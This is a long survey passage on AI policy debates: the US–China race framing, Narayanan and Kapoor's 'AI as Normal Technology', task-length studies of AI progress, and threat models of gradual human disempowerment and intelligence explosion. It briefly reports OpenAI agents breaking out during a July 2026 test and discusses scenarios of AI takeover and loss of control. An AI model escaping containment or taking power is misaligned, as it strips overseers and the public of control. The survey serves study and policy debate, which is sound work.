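Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race existed. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

There is fairly good evidence that the Chinese government is not racing to build AGI. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party treats AI as a tool for economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led race to AGI would probably require.

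Chinese scholars give a similar account. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the political scientist Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. This is slightly too strong, because the five-year plan published in March 2026 promised to "explore development paths" for AGI, according to Transformer. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which may sound less like a finish line than "AGI" does.

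The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Critics point out that Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending on computing power is weak evidence of low ambition, because Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best chips. A supporter of the export controls could read the same figures as a sign that the controls are working.

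Military rivalry is harder to dismiss. In the same collection, Qi Haotian describes AI as a new arena of military competition between China and the United States, in which neither side is willing to look weak and each side's deployments put pressure on the other. Qi fears that the two countries could "win the race but lose security".

Americans who want to win the race give their own reasons for fearing a loss. Schmidt and Work called the competition one of values. They described China's use of AI for surveillance at home as a "chilling precedent", and noted that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made most of the world's most advanced chips. Amodei has argued that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he hoped that a coalition of democracies could turn a temporary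 lead into a lasting one and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

Aschenbrenner also presented a lead as a way to make AI safer. If the United States were comfortably ahead, it could "cash in" part of the lead by spending extra months on making AI safe. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on dangerous AI. This is the most serious reply to Grace's objection, because it treats loss of control as a reason to race. The second table gives it some support, since holding back alone is the worst outcome there. After publishing the essays, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in chips, data centres and energy, so he also had money at stake.

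Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. China might refuse the deal, or attack before the United States had finished. A government that had won might have little interest in safety, and a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home as easily as one abroad. The plan also needs a leader confident enough to slow down, but everyone in a race learns to believe that the rival is just behind.

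They also warn that a race could cause a war well before anyone built a superintelligence. The race might lead governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and make them fear that the balance of power was about to shift, with Taiwan's chip factories as an obvious flashpoint. They think neither country would normally attack a nuclear-armed rival over data centres, but that the risk would grow if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

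If China is not racing to AGI, American talk of a race could still lead it to start. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that the us-against-them story wins government support at home but gives China a reason to join in. Grace's second table shows how this could happen without malice, since each side builds only because it expects the other to. Direct evidence that this has happened is thin, and the example here is a single anecdote. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line made life much harder for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. China's interest in its own chips, however, dates back at least to the 2017 plan.

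By late 2026 the two governments were both competing and negotiating. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start official talks on AI. In September, as the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slower pace, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised the United States would stay ahead. Talks can help two countries that both see a serious risk of losing control of AI, because each will hold back if it believes the other will. They help much less when a government thinks that risk is near zero, because its best move in Grace's first table is to build regardless of what the other side promises.

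## AI as a normal technology

People who doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive lead can find the fullest alternative account of its future in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool rather than a new species, and that it will change society over decades, through the choices of people and organisations. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. They argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. "Normal" is a frame in Entman's sense, and the comparison with electricity is the metaphor that supports it.

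### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which its use spreads and people reorganise their work around it. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the method and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and full adaptation might mean extremely personalised software.

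Methods can improve very quickly, but products take longer when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, which improved the driving further. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far companies could expand each round of testing. Exams are also a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which rewards recall of legal knowledge but measures little of the rest of a lawyer's work.

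Adoption is slower still. Although generative AI appeared to spread faster than personal computers, reaching 40% of American adults by August 2024, most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

The main precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, switching to electric power did little to raise factories' measured productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew in advance how to do this, so each industry had to experiment.

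Anyone who thinks of AI as electricity will look for dangers in how people use it, since electricity has no aims of its own. The comparison also doesn't present AI development as a race. But electricity can't improve its own technology, so the comparison hides the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that their thesis would hold even if this happened. They think many of the limits on AI's power are external, such as regulations, the time that drug trials take and the habits of organisations, so an AI system could not remove them by improving its own design.

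### Which risks come first

This view reverses the usual order of concern in AI safety.

| Risk | How Narayanan and Kapoor regard it | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, job losses in some occupations, concentrated power, surveillance, a weaker free press | The most important if AI is normal | Safety nets, competition, public money for journalism |
| Accidents | Familiar from other technologies | Market pressure, monitoring, safety rules |
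| Companies racing to cut corners | Familiar, and different in each industry | Rules for each industry |
| Deliberate misuse | Real | Protection where attacks land, such as email filters and checks on orders of dangerous materials |
| Catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong aims | Speculative | The same protections, and research |

"AI as Normal Technology" calls the risk of catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. The paper also argues that a company would be unlikely to give an AI system great power before it had behaved well in smaller jobs. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them, the company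 would not give it more tasks.

The break-ins of July 2026 challenge this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which leaves time to act after it is developed. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, before gradual trials in real jobs could begin. The damage was small, so the incident does not show that a catastrophe is likely, but it shows that AI can harm outsiders before it is released as a product.

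The essay also leaves out military AI, because it involves classified systems and needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission for anyone applying the essay to rivalry between the United States and China. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for thinking about accidents. Countries did not race to build unsafe reactors, because most of the harm would have fallen on their own people.

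### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience against catastrophic risks, which means acting beforehand to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict in detail. Examples include research, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for the people who defend computer networks. Narayanan and Kapoor reject what they call nonproliferation, or limiting who may have powerful AI. Nonproliferation measures include licences to build models, export controls and bans on open-weight models (ones that anybody can download and run).

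"AI as Normal Technology" argues against restricting who may build capable models, partly for practical reasons. Knowledge of how to build them is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce a restriction. If only a few companies may build AI, many products will depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model will affect every product built on it. A society that relied on secrecy would also be badly prepared if somebody stole a model.

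Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no compromise will satisfy everyone. Open models spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but releasing them could let loose something uncontrollable if it is not. They would still promote open models, cautiously, and change course if AI developed differently than they expect. Many of their other proposals, such as better early warning, would help in either case, so a government could adopt those without deciding whether AI is more like electricity or a chain reaction.

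### Critics and replies

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a detailed rebuttal from the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to buy modern AI for predicting sepsis, but many doctors started asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for the hospital. In one study they cite, 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. They also argue that because teenagers learn to drive in months, the two decades spent developing self-driving cars may only reflect how much data today's AI needs.

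The figure for doctors counts everyone who has ever used the chatbot, which is the kind of statistic Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. The rebuttal is more convincing on who has to adopt AI. In the AI 2027 scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their newest models in their own research, without the delays a hospital faces, so slow adoption elsewhere would not hold that research back.

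The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of the argument in 2026 but not the half about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They explained that the two halves rest on different grounds. Jobs change slowly because organisations do, but an attacker can do damage without waiting for any organisation to change. The danger from attackers depends on whether AI helps them more than it helps defenders. The comparison with electricity therefore supports the forecast about jobs but gives very little support to the advice about misuse.

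Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of computer security to assess the risk of misuse. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find software flaws on a superhuman scale. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the change was painful, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites for a time, and that AI could upset the balance again. They name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended.

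Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with nuclear weapons to explain why AI would be harder to restrict. Nuclear controls required a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck for AI, and think restrictions might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. Supporters of chip controls would say that advanced chips are the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those controls modest, but think they do little to keep dangerous abilities from the public while open models are only months behind the best models.

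"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges a weakness in its remedy, resilience. Resilience requires money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government has provided little of either, whereas the executive can impose a ban with a single decision. Someone who agreed with every argument for resilience might still choose restriction because it is the policy that will actually be enacted.

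Others object to the label. In a sympathetic Prospect article, the writer still worried about the word "normal". Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, told an audience of educators that calling AI normal is a rhetorical move. A reviewer on the law site Jotwell, however, praised the phrase as a catchphrase fit for a bumper sticker and expected people to misread it in useful ways. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but that it would not have conveyed their opposition to the superintelligence view. They chose "normal" partly for its effect on the argument, much as other writers choose the explosion metaphor.

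### The adoption figures for 2026

Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI use at work is widespread but limited. Fortune reported in December 2026, citing Census Bureau surveys, that a quarter of American businesses used AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

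Radiology also fits this view. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and according to Prospect it has 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the economy, but they are weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the end, and the AI 2027 scenario depends on what happens inside a few companies. Progress there has been much faster. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the previous year or two, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a May post in their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised Google for publishing too little evidence that its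 agents had built an operating system for $916, but they accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with almost no help.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each claim about superintelligence combines a direction with a speed. Low adoption is mainly evidence about the speed of economic change. A better test of the direction is Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI outperforms them at both, it will be harder to argue that human ability is already close to the limit at these tasks.

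### Rising tides and crashing waves

Water metaphors present progress as gradual but hard to stop. In a 1998 essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic, in the lowlands, was already under water. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination were among the peaks. Moravec expected the peaks to be submerged within about fifty years and proposed that people build arks.

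In Moravec's metaphor of AI as a flood, people have time to move to higher ground as the water rises, but it eventually covers all the land. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect people to take up new tasks as machines take over old ones, as if new hills kept appearing. They also expect much future work to consist of supervising AI.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) made the metaphor measurable in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. AI advances as a crashing wave if it suddenly goes from failing to succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, and as a rising tide if it improves at many tasks together. They had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what workers do, and asked experienced workers to rate the results. An answer passed if a manager would accept it without edits.

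The test is how sharply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, AI handles short tasks and fails at long ones, so each better model starts to succeed at the tasks just beyond the previous model's limit. Mertens and colleagues found a shallow fall, while data from METR's tests, mostly on software and research problems, gave a slope four times as steep. The table shows what each slope implies for a model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length.

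| | Tasks of that length | Ten times as long | A hundred times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace tasks (rising tide) | 60% | 53% | 47% |
| METR's tasks (crashing wave) | 60% | 34% | 15% |

The kind of work may explain the difference. A program either runs or doesn't, and one mistake can break it, whereas a manager may accept a memo with a weak paragraph. Both images could be right, each for a different part of the economy. If so, AI research resembles the tasks where waves are more likely.

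The same results also give two very different measures of progress. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to just over 70%, or roughly eight percentage points a year. But because success falls so slowly with task length, the newer models could reach 60% on tasks about forty times as long, which means that task length doubled every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer the first measure because a small rise in a nearly flat success curve will always produce a very short doubling time.

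The study concludes that governments have several years to prepare and that workers will find few text-based tasks where AI is not improving. If the trend continues, AI will succeed 88–97% of the time on most of these tasks by 2030. The study presents this as an upper bound because progress might slow. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models have doubled their pace of improvement from a baseline that covers almost the same period as the study, so the bound may be too low. The study gave the models all the information they needed, limited answers to 700 words and did not measure whether any employer would use the models.

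Describing AI as a tide or a wave makes it sound like a natural force. As with the waves in Covid-19 news, this draws attention to taking shelter and away from the companies that decide how fast to build AI.

### A gentle takeoff

In June 2025, Sam Altman combined explosive and gradual metaphors in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). It opened with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. But Altman also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", as quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

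Mixing explosive and gradual metaphors gives two reasons not to pause AI development. Stopping is impossible if the takeoff has begun and there is no way back, and unnecessary if change will be gentle. The remaining option is to continue and share the results. The web summary *Sam Altman on Singularity* describes Altman's plan as solving the alignment problem first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor also want wide access, but they reject the idea of superintelligence. They would also put most of the protection outside the model, whereas Altman's plan depends on aligning the model itself.

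The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was the opposite. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid growth, also read Altman's essay as persuasion in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, and noted that he was hardly impartial. Altman's essay had nearly 600,000 readers, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026).

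A smooth curve can still be very steep, so showing that change will be continuous is not enough to show that it will be "gentle." Altman also did not stick to the policy this picture suggested for long, and fifteen months later he endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

### Diffusion as state policy in China

China has made the spread of AI a national target. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for using AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets for the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents are above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It also sets a goal for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

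The chapters on the six fields treat AI as an input for every industry, from crop breeding to care for the elderly. This is also how electricity and the steam engine were used, though the chapters mention neither. The State Council asks companies to build AI into their organisation and business processes, and calls for pilot sites and for rules that tolerate failed trials. Factories similarly had to reorganise their work to benefit from electricity. The State Council also supports open-source models, and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to them. It treats safety as a condition of this growth, to be met through security assessments, new laws and work on the risks of opaque models.

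Narayanan and Kapoor would recognise much of this plan, including its support for retraining and its attention to lost jobs. But their essay cannot have inspired much of it, because the plan follows from China's own industrial policy. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent Everything* traces it to the country's 2017 AI plan, which American readers took as the start of a race. A country can also pursue diffusion to win that race. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that national power depends heavily on how well a country spreads new technology through its economy.

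Ministries have since written plans for individual sectors. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated into English by CSET, includes plans to select 1,000 model enterprises, and an education plan followed in 2026. The targets may be easier to meet than they sound, because the State Council counts AI-powered phones and computers as smart devices, and sales alone could raise the figure without much change in how people work. A factory under pressure to show that it uses AI could repeat the mistake of early buyers of electric motors, who installed them without changing the rest of the factory.

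## Gradual loss of human control as a catastrophe

Slow change is reassuring only if people can still change course along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect they can. Other researchers also expect AI to advance step by step, but think humanity could permanently lose control of its future in the process, even if no AI system plans a takeover.

### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence acting against people. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it might once have survived. She calls this a "boiling frog scenario", after the story of a frog that would jump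 out of hot water but stays in cool water as it is slowly heated, and dies.

To show how small harms might combine, Kasirzadeh imagines the world of 2040:

- AI-generated fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Criminals use poorly protected household devices to attack power grids and communication networks.
- Mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and people censor themselves because they think somebody may be watching.
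- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse and riots follow. Governments are too busy with their own crises, and too widely distrusted, to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

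People could survive each harm on the list by itself, but the harms are worse in combination. For example, a blackout is harder to manage when nobody can tell whether an emergency broadcast is genuine. Critics of the 2023 extinction statement complained that talk of extinction distracted the public from present harms. If the accumulative account is right, though, fraud, surveillance and job losses could contribute to an existential catastrophe, so reducing them also reduces that risk.

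The scenario explains the collapse better than it explains why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. That is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since Covid-19 spread everywhere and the world recovered.

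### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no final shock. It resembles the story Christiano told in 2019 about a civilisation that ends with a whimper, but it covers the economy, culture and the state. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
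2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
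5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others. A rich industry can buy political influence, for example, and use it to become richer.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends most on the second step. A café serves its customers well because they have money, which most of them earn by working. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising, while an automated security force might do neither.

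Culture depends on people too. Ideas that destroyed the communities that held them usually disappeared as well, which limited how harmful a lasting idea could be. AI systems can also carry ideas, even without a healthy community. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it seems to have spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

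Humans could lose control gradually without anyone intending it. A company whose staff check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind a rival that does not. Some people may prefer an endlessly patient AI companion to a human one. Students also have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and a stronger reason to automate.

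### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Taxes show the mechanism most clearly. Suppose a government considers cutting $5 billion a year from schools and clinics. The cut would leave people less healthy and less skilled, so they would earn and spend 10% less. The table compares the effect on the budget before and after AI takes over most work. The numbers are invented.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
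|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's wages and spending | 80 | 10 |
| Taxes on company profits, mostly from AI in the second case | 20 | 190 |
| Saved by the cut | 5 | 5 |
| Lost because people earn and spend 10% less | 8 | 1 |
| Effect of the cut on the budget | −3 | +4 |
| Taxes on people lost in a one-month general strike | 6.7 | 0.8 |

While the economy depends on human workers, a finance ministry has its own reason to protect schools. Once AI replaces those workers, the ministry gains from closing schools. Citizens can still vote against the cut, but they have lost an ally inside the government, and strikes no longer put pressure on it.

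The government might then tax AI profits more heavily and pay everyone a basic income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would now depend on the government, which would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. Redistribution solves the economic problem only as long as the state acts in its citizens' interests, and the companies that pay 95% of its revenue can pressure it by threatening to leave, financing campaigns and supplying the AI systems through which voters get their news.

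The closest real cases are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments can often ignore the public and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter. No oil state fully tests the argument either way, because all of them still need people as soldiers, officials and workers.

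Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming. Warning signs such as wages could be misleading, because in a simplified model that the paper adapts from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

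The milder outcome could still be a catastrophe if people cannot reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully limits permanent disempowerment to cases where people have lost influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People delegate decisions all the time and can usually take them back. In the tax example, what matters is therefore whether voters could still reverse the changes if they wanted to, not how much of the work AI does.

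A gradual loss of control could still happen quickly. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result. He thought this would most likely happen in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s. On that timeline, a legislature would have time to pass only a few major laws.

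### Why aligning each system may not be enough

Citizens could lose influence even if alignment research succeeded completely and every AI system did what its user wanted. A company's AI could correctly advise the directors that they would make more money by replacing the staff. The finance ministry's AI could correctly advise it to keep the AI companies happy, and a voter's AI could find exactly the entertainment the voter asked for.

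A threat model of this kind leads to different remedies from a sudden takeover, as the table shows.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Whether a model has dangerous abilities or deceives its operators | AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how far people can understand new laws |
| What to limit | The development and release of dangerous models | Decisions that AI may make alone, and property that AI may own |
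| What to strengthen | Control over each AI system, and emergency plans | Democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests |
| Who must act | Mainly AI companies and the agencies that oversee them | Those, and also legislatures, courts, tax authorities and schools |

Kasirzadeh similarly argues that decisive risks call for central control, much like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for signs of a crash. She recommends using both approaches.

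The remedies for gradual disempowerment are vague, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They expect limits on AI to work only as stopgaps. Every limit reduces some of AI's benefits, so companies will look for ways around it, and countries with strict limits may fall behind those without them. More democracy might not help much if AI-driven culture has already changed what voters want. Their last proposal, research into aligning a whole civilisation of people and AI systems, describes the goal more than a way to reach it.

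The plan recommends progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to give money to people, but the paper itself argues that a state that relies on such taxes will care less about its citizens. A tax could avoid this problem if people received the money as property that the government could not easily take back. But only the state can enforce property rights, so citizens would still depend on it.

### Would loyal AI protect people?

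Critics find the citizens in this story strangely helpless. The voter with the entertaining AI could ask it for political advice instead. If everybody had a capable and loyal AI adviser, those advisers could invest people's savings, explain new laws and warn of a loss of influence in time to stop it. People would own the AI systems and so would receive the income from them. These critics find gradual disempowerment convincing only if the AI systems are misaligned after all, or if a few people take control of them.

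Defenders of the argument reply that ownership may not be enough. English landowners entered the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The same example also supports the other side, since many aristocrats still lived comfortably afterward and most people now think the change was good. But the aristocrats lost power to other humans, who still needed a society in which humans could live.

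A harder problem is that good advice does not remove a conflict of interest. The two countries in Grace's first arms-race game know every payoff, and both still build weapons. Loyal AI advisers might help them negotiate a treaty and check that both sides kept it, or each might help its own side gain an advantage. One of the paper's co-authors has said that much depends on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent. Nobody knows which will happen. The objection therefore makes disempowerment seem less likely but does not rule it out, and it is a reason to make capable AI advisers available to everyone.

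### Would the ending be sudden after all?

Kings are a common example of people who kept their titles but lost their power. The British tax office still collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. One of the paper's co-authors used this comparison to argue that people could remain the official owners and rulers of a world they no longer controlled.

A critic answered that kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after defying Parliament. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. If AI followed that pattern, a few violent takeovers would come first, followed by peaceful surrenders, which is much closer to the older picture of an AI takeover.

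Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of this objection. Both gradual accounts include many feedback loops that make matters worse, but hardly any that slow the process down, and they treat people mostly as onlookers. People would probably resist, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did in 2023 when they struck for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects different countries to take different paths, and thinks that the expectation of superintelligence could by itself cause a social upheaval before the technology exists. That upheaval might even prevent the technology from arriving.

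Leaving out resistance is a serious flaw in the argument that humans could gradually lose control, but resistance does not fully answer that argument. The machine-breakers failed to get rid of the looms. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed people to write scripts. If AI removes that need, each later strike will be weaker than the last, so resistance is most likely to work early, when the loss of influence is still small and hard to prove.

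### Does the argument need the frog?

Real frogs generally leave slowly heated water if they can get out. This doesn't undermine the argument, because neither version depends on people failing to notice the danger. In Kasirzadeh's account of politics, citizens resist surveillance, and governments respond by watching them more closely. Her scenario also ends with a sudden blackout, which has no counterpart in the story of the frog. Her comparison elsewhere in the paper to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure is more accurate.

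The frog metaphor fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument even less well. A frog can save itself by jumping once it notices the heat, but a company that notices the danger and gives up AI may just lose its customers to competitors that keep using it. Even if everyone saw what was happening, each might be unable to stop it alone.

The boiling frog image may still influence which remedy people think of first. If the problem is that nobody notices the danger growing, society needs better monitoring, which both papers call for. If people can see the danger but would lose too much by acting alone, they need binding agreements, a remedy that the story of a single frog doesn't suggest. The story also draws attention away from whoever is causing the danger.

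### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

The idea soon found a place in AI research. A shorter version of the argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Position* (2025), appeared in the proceedings of ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Several papers in 2026 then tried to make the concept more precise or apply it:

- *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. It treats deferring to an AI as harmful only when this distorts a person's view of reality, values or actions, and expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone.
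- *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts from what people want to keep control of, instead of what AI can do. Humanity might then keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling every AI system.
- *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders could lose authority too gradually to notice in time. It also points out that the concept still lacks a clear formal definition, even for military systems alone.
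- *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective for AI systems that is meant to preserve human power.

The idea also reached the general public. On October 19, 2026, a month after the alarm over Coxon's resignation, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* described it as possibly the hardest AI doom scenario to stop. As the headline implies, a slow loss of influence was much less familiar than a sudden takeover.

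The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. This requirement resembles one of the remedies for gradual disempowerment, but legislators agreed on it before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 covers how companies manage their models, so it would not give a finance ministry a reason to keep funding schools.

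## The 2026 warnings of an intelligence explosion

A gradual loss of human influence would leave legislators at least some time to respond. On September 28, 2026, a group of 22 researchers warned heads of government that AI might soon leave legislators almost none. They used Good's old phrase, "intelligence explosion". The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that all 22 wrote in a personal capacity.

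### Two forecasts from 2025

The year before these warnings, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) asked in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* what people should do before AI begins to speed up science and technology. In a summary for Forethought, they expected a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, partly because the amount of thinking that AI models can do was growing more than twentyfold a year. Despite the paper's title, this forecast does not depend on Good's feedback loop, as they wrote that they would expect very rapid development even if AI never improved its own software.

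Besides AI takeover, the challenges they list include new weapons, the concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They also ask which of these problems people could leave to a well-behaved superintelligence. Some cannot wait, because they arise early or the chance to influence them soon passes.

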